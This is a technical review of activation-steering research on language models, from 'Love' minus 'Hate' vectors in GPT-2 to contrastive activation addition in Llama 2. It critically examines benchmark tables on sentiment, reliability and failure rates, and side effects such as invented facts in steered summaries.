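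Turner and colleagues subtract "Hate" because adding "Love" alone worked less well. A model's states share a large common component, and multiplying the "Love" state by 5 multiplies this component too. For example, suppose the state at "Love" is (10, 1) and the state at "Hate" is (10, −1), where the first number is the common component and the second is the sentiment. Adding five times "Love" to a negative state (10, −1) gives (60, 4). Adding five times the difference gives (10, 9), which leaves the common component unchanged.

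The next layer normalises the state before using it. Dividing each state by its length gives a sentiment value of 4/60.1, or 0.07, without the subtraction and 9/13.5, or 0.67, with it. The negative state started at about −0.10, so the subtraction makes the change in this value more than four times as large. Subtracting a neutral prompt, such as a space, instead of an opposite word can also remove much of the common component.

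There is little evidence that subtracting "Hate" works better than adding "Love" alone. In the published example where "Love" alone failed, the researchers added it before layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, and GPT-2-XL continued the prompt with insults. But the "Love" minus "Hate" example used layer 6 and a coefficient of 5, so the two examples differ in more than the subtraction. A reader of the original write-up compared 5 × "Love" with 5 × ("Love" − "Hate") in a blind test, and found the first more loving 15 times, the second more loving 12 times, and each more coherent 13 times. A member of the team replied that the evidence for pairing probably came from early tests with other prompts.

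### Reversing the sentiment of film reviews

One chosen completion is weak evidence of how often the method works. In a larger test, Turner and colleagues had two Meta models, OPT-6.7B and Llama-3-8B, continue 1,000 randomly sampled IMDB reviews with the opposite sentiment. They scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier. They also measured disfluency, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model, so lower values are better.

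| Method | Positive to negative (%) | Disfluency | Negative to positive (%) | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 17.5 | 9.0 | 44.5 | 9.4 |
| OPT, "Love"/"Hate" vector | 43.2 | 24.2 | 56.4 | 21.0 |
| OPT, prompt only | 30.7 | 53.5 | 36.5 | 50.9 |
| FUDGE | 53.2 | 25.1 | 55.1 | 22.7 |
| OPT, PREADD | 63.1 | 68.4 | 62.4 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3, unsteered | 13.8 | 5.8 | 41.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3, "Love"/"Hate" vector | 26.8 | 8.6 | 66.9 | 15.2 |

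FUDGE and PREADD both adjust next-word probabilities rather than the model's internal states. FUDGE uses a trained classifier to predict which words will lead to the desired kind of text. PREADD compares the model's predictions with and without an extra prompt and exaggerates the difference.

Steering raised the success rate by between 12 and 26 percentage points. These experiments are better evidence than the "I hate you because" example, because the vector changes only the first few positions of a review that may contain many emotional words further on. The model can't have changed its tone just because the addition erased all of them. But unsteered OPT and Llama 3 already turned more than 40% of negative reviews positive, so the 66.9% for Llama 3 includes a lot of continuations that would have counted as successes anyway. (An appendix gives the improvement for OPT in this direction as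 21 points, but the table shows about 12.)

The abstract claims the best results so far for turning negative reviews positive. That claim depends on results from Llama 3, but the researchers didn't run any of the rival methods on that model. On OPT, PREADD did better than the steering vector, both at turning negative reviews positive and at the reverse. The comparison is also uneven because the rivals' scores came from an earlier paper that used different sampling settings and, for PREADD, a different model to measure fluency.

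The later version, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), drops the claim and reports new experiments on Llama 3.1 with a different sentiment classifier. It adds Language Model Arithmetic (LMA), which combines the predictions of several models.

| Method | Positive to negative (%) | Disfluency | Negative to positive (%) | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 20.7 | 17.2 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
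| Prompt only | 26.5 | 17.9 | 24.6 | 18.4 |
| FUDGE | 36.7 | 17.9 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| PREADD | 42.0 | 19.3 | 33.9 | 19.1 |
| "Love"/"Hate" vector | 39.5 | 29.2 | 34.9 | 29.3 |
| LMA | 42.3 | 16.7 | 37.8 | 16.7 |
| LMA with a classifier | 47.1 | 17.0 | 45.9 | 17.5 |

Steering still clearly beats a plain prompt, and it is about as successful as PREADD. LMA is more successful in both directions, and its text is more fluent than the unsteered model's. Steering is the only method in the table that makes the text much less fluent. Its remaining advantage is that it requires neither training nor a second model.

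The success rate of unsteered Llama on negative reviews fell from 41.7% in the first version to 20.0% in the second. The model changed slightly between versions, and the classifier and sampling settings also changed. A success rate of 35% or 67% is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of an unsteered model under the same conditions.

### Side effects

Turner and colleagues also report that steering hardly affects a model's general knowledge. They tested GPT-2-XL on 29,774 sentences with a missing word, such as one about what a salad spinner removes, and the correct answer ranked about as high with steering as without it. However, they used a "wedding" vector, not "Love" minus "Hate". In their other tests of the wedding vector on general text, its coefficient was 1, and it did not make sentences unrelated to weddings harder to predict.

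The closest evidence for the sentiment vector comes from the film reviews. Besides losing fluency, Llama 3's continuations became less similar in content to the reviews. Their similarity score fell from 0.426 to 0.275 when the researchers steered negative reviews towards positive. Some decline is unavoidable because a good continuation with the opposite sentiment has to disagree with the review.

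*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* reports that the same vector also lowered the toxicity score, by 20% on one set of prompts and 6% on another. On the second set, disfluency rose from 19.3 to 48.0. Toxic text is usually negative, so a sentiment vector could explain the lower toxicity, but so could a vector for politeness or affection.

An early experiment with restaurant reviews shows how a vector can include something other than sentiment. The researchers added a "worst" vector to GPT-2-XL and measured how well the model predicted 300 reviews of a buffet in Las Vegas. At most layers, the vector made negative reviews easier to predict, as intended, but it did the same for neutral and positive reviews to a lesser extent. The vector probably also makes review text more likely in general, whether positive or negative. Testing only negative reviews would have made the vector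 look more specific to negative sentiment than it was.

### Steering GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-2-XL. Tigges and colleagues steered it with their sentiment direction instead of a pair of words. They used one prompt, which praises a film and ends with "I thought the movie was just very".

They added between 0 and −20 times the direction to the first layer's residual stream on every run of the model, then asked GPT-4 to classify the completions. The completions became more negative in sentiment as the coefficient decreased, but remained at least partly coherent.

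Tigges and colleagues warn that such additions can take the states outside their normal range. In their data, the sentiment activations of ordinary web text at this layer range from roughly −4 to 2. If they scaled the direction the same way in both experiments, a coefficient of −20 shifts a state by about three times the width of that range. They still find the result credible because the change was smooth and patching had already shown that the direction affects the output.

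The smooth change makes a sudden breakdown less likely, but the experiment used only one prompt and no random direction for comparison. The prompt is strongly positive, so anything that made GPT-2 small ignore it would reduce the share of positive completions. The prompt also ends just before an adjective, and changing that one word could be enough to make GPT-4 label the completion negative.

An informal experiment from 2026 required GPT-2 small to write more than an adjective. Anthropic had just reported that emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model trained to follow instructions, changed its behaviour in predictable ways. An enthusiast then looked for a fear direction in GPT-2 small, using 40 pairs of frightening and calm situations described without emotional words, such as a parking garage at midnight and a living room at sunset.

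The mean difference separated fear from calm at all 12 layers, with no overlap on ten held-out pairs. Cohen's d (the difference between the means divided by a standard deviation) was between 1.50 and 1.86, which is surprisingly low for groups that don't overlap. These values would make sense if the standard deviation was calculated from all the prompts together, because d could then never be much above 2. In that case, the groups were further apart than these values would normally mean.

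Steering worked much less well. The experimenter added the fear direction at layer 7 while GPT-2 continued a question about having read a roommate's private messages. At a strength of 5, the text stayed on topic but became a made-up story of romantic betrayal. At 10, the model repeated "I was so confused", and at 15 it repeated a phrase about being angry. Negative strengths made the text incoherent immediately. Anthropic also found that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly towards anger could produce something other than anger. GPT-2's switch from confusion to anger looks similar, but it is probably not the same effect, because small models often repeat themselves when something disturbs their internal states.

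The experimenter suggests that fear directions may be common in language models but that a small model is too fragile to steer coherently. The claim about fragility is plausible, but Tigges and colleagues got fairly coherent text from the same model with a coefficient of −20. The experiments differ in layer, prompt and emotion, and perhaps in vector length. Even without steering, GPT-2 small would struggle to give sensible advice about a roommate. The comparison with Claude can't separate the effect of size from the effect of instruction tuning.

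### What can be inferred from a successful vector?

Turner and colleagues argue that successful steering is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the model uses the information. They also suggest that a direction for love and hate stays roughly the same across many inputs. Their results support a modest version of this second claim, because states from the word "Love" can change the tone of text on another subject. That would be unlikely if GPT-2-XL represented sentiment in an unrelated way in every context.

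It is much harder to infer from successful steering that the vector is the model's representation of sentiment. A small addition αv changes the logit difference by about α(w·v), so only the part of v along w, the direction in which the difference increases fastest, has any effect. In GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions, the cosine between w and a random vector is typically about 0.025. A steering vector with a cosine of 0.25 would have ten times the effect of a random vector of the same length, yet 94% of its squared length would be perpendicular to w. A vector can therefore steer the model successfully even if most of it has little effect on the logit difference.

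This also helps explain a result that puzzled Turner and colleagues, who had expected that removing half of the numbers in a vector would ruin it. When they added only the first n of the 1,600 numbers in a "wedding" vector, the completions mentioned weddings more as n increased. Because w·v is a sum of 1,600 products, half of the numbers should give roughly half of the effect if the products are spread evenly. On one prompt, the first 1,120 numbers worked better than all 1,600. Some of the products can be negative, and leaving them out increases the sum. The result therefore doesn't require individual dimensions of the residual stream to have a special role, although Turner and colleagues take it as evidence that they do.

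Steering could also work just by making certain words more likely. When the researchers added a "weddings" vector to "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the word "wedding" accounted for more than 30 times as much of the change in the model's predictions as any other word. In a larger sample of web text, "bride" became about five times as probable. Changing word probabilities can easily change the sentiment of a film review, since writing "awful" instead of "great" usually reverses the verdict. FUDGE and PREADD change a text's sentiment using only next-word probabilities, so a change in sentiment alone can't show that an internal state represents sentiment.

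In GPT-2 small, part of this effect may bypass the later layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector added at the last position is still there when the unembedding computes the logits. Suppose the unembedding vector for "great" minus the one for "terrible" has a dot product of 0.2 with the sentiment direction. Ignoring normalisation, adding −20 times the direction lowers the logit difference by 4, which reduces the probability of "great" relative to "terrible" by a factor of about 55, even if no later layer responds. Subtracting the added vector just before the unembedding would test this. If the completions were still negative, the later layers must have responded to the vector.

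The "Love"/"Hate" vector has no such direct route, because the researchers add it at the start of the prompt and the model writes at the end. Attention heads have to carry its effect forward. They might carry a general positive tone, or something close to the word "Love", which would make related words more likely.

Turner and colleagues tested whether steering is just a way of inserting a word. In GPT-2-XL, they took "Anger" minus "Calm" from the embeddings instead of the states before layer 20, and added it before layer 20 as usual. The completions were hardly angrier, so the earlier layers must contribute something important. States from early layers are much shorter vectors than those at layer 20, which could explain part of the difference. When they took the vector from just before layer 2 and lengthened it to match the usual vector, it worked better, but still not as well as the usual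 one.

They also compared a "weddings" vector with adding the word "weddings" to the start of the text. Both made sentences about weddings easier to predict. The vector reduced perplexity (roughly, the number of words the model is choosing between) by 12.5%, and the word reduced it by 11%. On other sentences, the word raised perplexity by 13.2%, while the vector lowered it by 0.6%. So the vector does not act like an extra word, but it could still raise the probability of a group of related words. Neither test used sentiment.

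A better test would apply the vector to a review and ask the model for a verdict that doesn't use emotional words, such as a star rating or whether the reviewer would watch the film again. If the same vector changed all of these answers consistently, at a magnitude that occurs in the model's ordinary activations, a general effect on sentiment would be a better explanation than a boost to particular words. Even then, the model might compute the verdict differently when it isn't steered.

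One vector's failure does not show that a model cannot be steered. The researchers spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French and found none. A reader later posted code for 56 additions, and when the researchers applied these before layer 20, the model soon switched to French. GPT-2-XL could evidently be steered into French, but the first few prompt pairs had not produced the right vector. The fear experiment tried only one vector at one layer on one prompt, so it leaves open whether a better choice would steer GPT-2 small.

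## How reliable steering vectors are and how they depend on the prompts

The "Love" minus "Hate" vector comes from a single pair of prompts, so it reflects everything that differs between the two words, including how GPT-2 splits them into tokens. Averaging over many pairs should remove most of these accidental differences. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) presents a steering method based on this idea, called CAA.

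Their prompts are multiple-choice questions with two options. In one of them, the developers want the model to use more slang, and it can consent (A) or refuse (B). To get a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept such changes, the researchers end the positive prompt with "A" and the negative prompt with "B". Averaging over N questions gives

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the states at the answer letter in the two versions of question i. While the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of v at every position after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), but not sentiment.

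### What averaging removes

The difference for pair i, Δᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻, has a part s that all pairs share and a part nᵢ that varies from pair to pair and averages to zero. In the average of N differences, s keeps its full length, while the leftover of the varying parts shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the varying parts are typically r times as long as s and point in unrelated directions, the cosine similarity between v and s is about

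1/√(1 + r²/N)

In the sentiment texts of Du and colleagues, the average direction accounted for 17% to 30% of the squared length of an individual difference, so a realistic r is between about 1.5 and 2.2. With r = 2, the cosine is 0.45 for one pair, 0.85 for 10 pairs, 0.98 for 80 and 0.99 for 250. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the first few dozen pairs.

### Differences that all the pairs share

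The average approaches s regardless of what s contains. The table uses invented numbers to split the differences between paired texts' states into three components, for a hypothetical dataset in which every positive text is longer than its negative partner.

| Pair | Sentiment | Length | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 0 |

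The topic entries cancel in the average, but the text-length entries do not, and they account for 69% of the vector's squared norm. Adding a thousand more pairs of the same kind would not change the average. Making the negative text longer in half of the pairs fixes the problem, because the length entries become 3, 3, −3 and −3 and the average becomes (2, 0, 0). With CAA, a researcher can balance the answer letters in the same way by making "A" the positive answer to half of the questions.

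Choosing a different formula for the vector doesn't solve the problem. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the vector v that minimises the average of ‖a⁺ − a⁻ − v‖², the squared distance between a positive state and its steered negative partner. In the example, this error is 8.5 for (2, 3, 0), which includes length, and 17.5 for the pure sentiment vector (2, 0, 0). Including length lowers the error because the positive texts in this dataset are longer. Im and Li also compared the mean difference with vectors from PCA and from a linear classifier, on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The mean difference gave the desired answers the highest average probability on all seven, but its quality is still limited by the quality of the pairs.

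Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, therefore concentrate on writing better pairs. They name length, syntax, word overlap, answer format and the framing of the task as differences that can end up in a vector. Their vectors make a model prefer one word to a related one, such as "bank" to "treasury". Each prompt is a guessing game. The clues "money, finance, teller, account" suggest a bank, while "money, finance, bonds, reserve" suggest a treasury, and the two shared clues keep the topic constant. GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, and four filters reduce them to about 130:

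- A set of fixed rules removes clues that give the word away, vague clues such as "thing", and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o checks the remaining pairs for balance, leaks and suitable clues.
- A linear classifier has to be able to tell the model's states on the positive and negative lists apart.
- A final check removes near-duplicates.

Two of these filters can let flawed data through. The length rule limits how much the lengths can differ, but not which side is longer, so a dataset whose positive lists are always one token longer would pass. The classifier can succeed by using any consistent difference, including an unintended one, so this filter may even favour flawed pairs.

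The vectors nevertheless work well in Llama-3.1-8B. In a test on refusal, GPT-4o scored answers from 0 to 2. The AutoLexSteer vector raised the score on harmful requests from 0.46 to 1.66, while CAA raised it to 1.36. On harmless requests, where refusing is a mistake, AutoLexSteer raised the score from 0.08 to only 0.28, while CAA raised it to 0.58. The results for honesty against sycophancy were similar. This is good evidence that the choice of prompts matters, but it doesn't show that the filters are responsible, because AutoLexSteer also replaces multiple-choice questions with clue lists and averages three contrasts. Wang and colleagues describe the results on behaviour as preliminary.

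They also compared vectors that lead to the same word from different starting words, such as "treasury" and "lender" for "bank". In the three cases they show, the cosine similarities were only around 0.3 to 0.4. So a vector depends heavily on what the researcher subtracts, and the same may be true of "Love" minus "Hate" and "great" minus "terrible".

### How often steering has the opposite effect

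Panickssery and colleagues reported averages over 50 test questions per behaviour, which can hide many individual failures. Most of the averages moved as intended, but in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues were the first to measure these failures, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They tested CAA in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them about a model's attitudes and personality. For each question, they varied the vector's multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit difference between the two answers. A positive slope means the vector works as intended. In several datasets, nearly half of the questions had a negative slope.

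A failure rate near 50% is what we would expect from a vector that has nothing to do with the behaviour, because if its effects were small and scattered evenly around zero, half of them would be negative. A vector that reliably did the opposite of what it should would have a failure rate close to 100%.

Part of the variation comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B stood for the positive answer, and did the same for "Yes" and "No". The vectors still worked better when the desired answer had one of the two letters, and which letter that was differed between datasets. Balancing the letters can remove the average difference between A and B from the vector, but it can't make the model respond equally strongly for both. In many datasets, the answer format leaves much of the variation unexplained.

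Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour and the prompts than on the model, although two chat models are a small sample.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 of these datasets in the same Llama model. They computed each vector from 250 pairs and applied it with a multiplier of 1 on 500 other questions. The vectors shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. Because the study used the same model and questions as the earlier work, it mainly confirms that result and doesn't show whether it holds in other settings.

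They also tried seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included a final answer, an instruction and five worked examples. Every format worked on average, and none was clearly better than the others. Yet vectors for the same behaviour from different formats could have a cosine similarity as low as 0.07. As with different fitting methods, similar success does not mean that two sets of prompts produce the same direction.

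### Why agreement between pairs should predict reliability

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends these experiments in a master's thesis, which appeared online in February 2026. The thesis asks why some behaviours are easier to steer than others and proposes a measure of how well the pairs agree. It is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector:

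agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ (Δᵢ·v) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), then v is (3, 0) and the agreement is 0.95. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), then v is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.32. Adding Δᵢ to a pair's negative state gives its positive state. The share of this change that v supplies is v·Δᵢ/‖Δᵢ‖², which is 90% in the first example and 10% in the second. When a vector supplies only a tenth of the required change, its side effects can easily outweigh its intended effect. If the cosine between v and Δᵢ is negative, adding v moves the state away from its positive version. New texts should show the same pattern if they resemble the pairs.

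The results fit this explanation. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The same was true of a second measure, the distance between the positive and negative groups along v relative to their spread:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group's projections onto v.

High agreement can also be misleading, because an unintended difference raises it if all the pairs share that difference. In the example with text length, the agreement is 0.82, but it would be 0.67 without the length component and with the same sentiment component. Braun's comparison of prompt formats may be a real case. Adding instructions made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors did not steer clearly better. If every positive prompt has one instruction and every negative prompt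 has another, all the pairs share the difference between the instructions. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours within one format than for choosing between formats.

Agreement between each pair's difference and the average difference also depends on the number of pairs, because the average includes each of these differences. For N random differences in a space with many dimensions, agreement is about 1/√N, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs and 0.32 for 10. For a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate", it is always 1.

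Braun also found that a linear classifier could separate the positive and negative states when v did not, even for behaviours that are hard to steer. However, Braun fitted and displayed the classifier on the same 1,000 states, which have 4,096 dimensions, so the separation does not show that the model has a usable direction that CAA misses. The same problem applies to the 55 fitting adjectives in GPT-2 small.

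### Sample size, transfer and damage

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), Hao, Panda and colleagues varied the number of prompt pairs used to compute steering vectors for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The vectors targeted personality traits, political bias and behaviours such as power-seeking. Steering improved little beyond about 80 pairs, though the paper also gives an estimate of 100.

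Braun found a similar pattern in the vectors themselves. For most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. The 150 pairs were among the 500, which raises the cosine slightly, and even random differences would have given about 0.55. These numbers fit the earlier formula, in which most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen pairs. A stable vector may still be the wrong one, because more data can't correct an unintended difference that all the pairs share.

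How well a vector transfers depends on how different the new text is. Tan and colleagues kept the multiple-choice questions and added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer without these instructions were mostly easy to steer with them (rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). Panickssery and colleagues found that their vectors also affected free-form answers, but most of their open questions were multiple-choice questions with the options removed. Hao and colleagues wrote 540 new questions like those users might ask, and the vectors made no obvious difference on these.

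Steering also damaged the models in other ways. Hao and colleagues took answers from the unsteered 8-billion-parameter model and found that steering raised their perplexity on almost every topic. This test is biased against steering, because nearly any change to a model, even an improvement, makes its old answers less likely. Scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, are better evidence of harm. A vector from one pair lowered them by 31% in the smaller model and 60% in the larger one. With five or more pairs, the smaller model's scores did not fall, but the larger one's still fell by 7% to 14%.

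These MMLU results conflict with the paper's conclusion that larger models resist damage better. The paper based that conclusion on coherence ratings, which fell faster in the smaller model as the multiplier increased. Both findings can be true, since a model may write coherently and still answer more questions incorrectly. The multipliers are also hard to compare between the two models because the models' states and vectors differ in length.

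### Steering the sentiment of summaries

None of these reliability studies measured sentiment, but Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) did in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Findings of EACL 2026). They steered summaries of news articles, chat conversations and scientific papers, using thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They derived the sentiment vector from 100 pairs of similarly structured sentences, each pair containing a positive and a negative sentence about the same subject.

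The table compares steering with prompting when the Llama model with 1 billion parameters summarises news articles. The prompt asked for a summary emphasising either positive outcomes or negative consequences. Two methods score sentiment from −1 to 1. One uses a word list with rules for things like negation, and the other uses a trained classifier.

| Condition | Word list | Classifier | Average |
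|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, multiplier −2 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Steering, multiplier −1 | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| Prompt for a negative summary | −0.42 | −0.18 | −0.30 |
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Prompt for a positive summary | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Steering, multiplier 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Steering, multiplier 2 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Steering with a multiplier of 1 is about as strong as prompting. The positive prompt did slightly better, contrary to the paper's caption, which says that steering matches or exceeds prompting. For negative summaries, the stronger method depends on which of the two scores is used. Steering is clearly stronger only at a multiplier of 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective, because prompting improved more with size.

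These results on transfer are more encouraging than those of Hao and colleagues. A vector made from single sentences changed the tone of summaries of news, conversations and research papers, so steering vectors don't always transfer poorly. But the table shows only averages, so we can't see how many summaries became more negative when the vector should have made them more positive.

Strong steering damaged the text, first by introducing invented facts that suited the desired tone and then, at higher multipliers, by causing repetition of words associated with it. Invented facts were much more common when steering sentiment than when steering readability, probably because a more favourable summary often needs more favourable events. In one unsteered summary from the 1-billion-parameter model, people had criticised the airline Finnair over its statements about flying in Ukrainian airspace. With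 a multiplier of 1.5, the summary began by saying that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

In Llama 8B, similarity to human-written summaries stayed stable for sentiment multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5 and then fell. The Finnair example is at the edge of this range, but in a smaller model, which probably tolerates less steering. Such similarity scores can stay high when a summary reverses a fact but keeps most of the wording. They may also fall just because steering changed the tone as intended, since the human-written summaries are neutral. Prompting for sentiment also lowered the similarity slightly, but otherwise had little effect on quality.

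Braun and colleagues got the best balance by combining steering with prompting. In Gemma 12B, a multiplier of 0.5 with a matching prompt moved the average sentiment to about 0.5, whereas steering alone needed a multiplier of about 1.5. They also tried not adding the vector when the state was already further along the sentiment direction than the average positive example. In Gemma 4B, this reduced the damage but also weakened the effect on sentiment in news summaries.

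Combining a steering vector with a system prompt doesn't always help with other behaviours. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Panickssery and colleagues found that a system prompt alone worked better than a vector alone for three of seven behaviours and worse for the other four. Using both gave the strongest effect for five behaviours, but for refusal and sycophancy, adding the vector to the prompt slightly reduced the behaviour it was supposed to increase.

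### What carries over to sentiment in GPT-2

If all the positive prompts share an unintended difference from the negative ones, averaging will include that difference in the steering vector for a model of any size, including GPT-2. The film-review template of Tigges and colleagues keeps format and length constant, but not other properties of the adjectives, such as formality.

Their 55 adjectives are fewer than the 80 pairs that Hao and colleagues recommend, but the number needed depends on how much the pairs vary, and single adjectives in a fixed sentence should vary less than whole questions do. The agreement measure is less suitable for these adjectives because it changes with how the words are paired, and a word such as "superb" has no natural negative partner. The mean difference is the same for any pairing. The separation measure d′ also avoids this problem because it compares the two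 groups as a whole.

The failure rates are much harder to apply to GPT-2. The figure of one third comes from a chat model with 7 billion parameters answering questions about its attitudes. Sentiment is probably easier to steer than most of these behaviours, since it is one of the largest differences among the adjectives in GPT-2 small. Swapping sentiment activations along the mean difference changed 82% of Pythia-1.4b's answers on the template, but only 17% on real film reviews. Both figures come from patching, so they don't measure how often adding a fixed vector would move a text the wrong way.

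The steering experiments on GPT-2 small each used a single prompt, so they also can't show how often a steering vector shifts the logit difference the wrong way. To estimate that rate, one could add the mean difference vector from the template to GPT-2 small's activations on 500 phrases from the Treebank and record the change in the logit difference for each phrase. If the change went the wrong way for a third of the phrases, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length would show how often the logit difference shifts in each direction by chance.

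The summarization study is the closest evidence on text quality. Its smaller models became incoherent at lower multipliers than its larger ones, and GPT-2 small has about a fifth as many parameters as the smallest of them. GPT-2 small therefore probably has a narrower range of useful multipliers, although differences in age and training could also matter. GPT-2-XL is larger than three of the thirteen models, so its size is within the range tested. The comparison with prompting is less relevant to both GPT-2 models, because OpenAI trained them to continue text, not to follow instructions. A fairer comparison would put a few sentences with the desired sentiment before the text and measure whether GPT-2 continues in the same tone.
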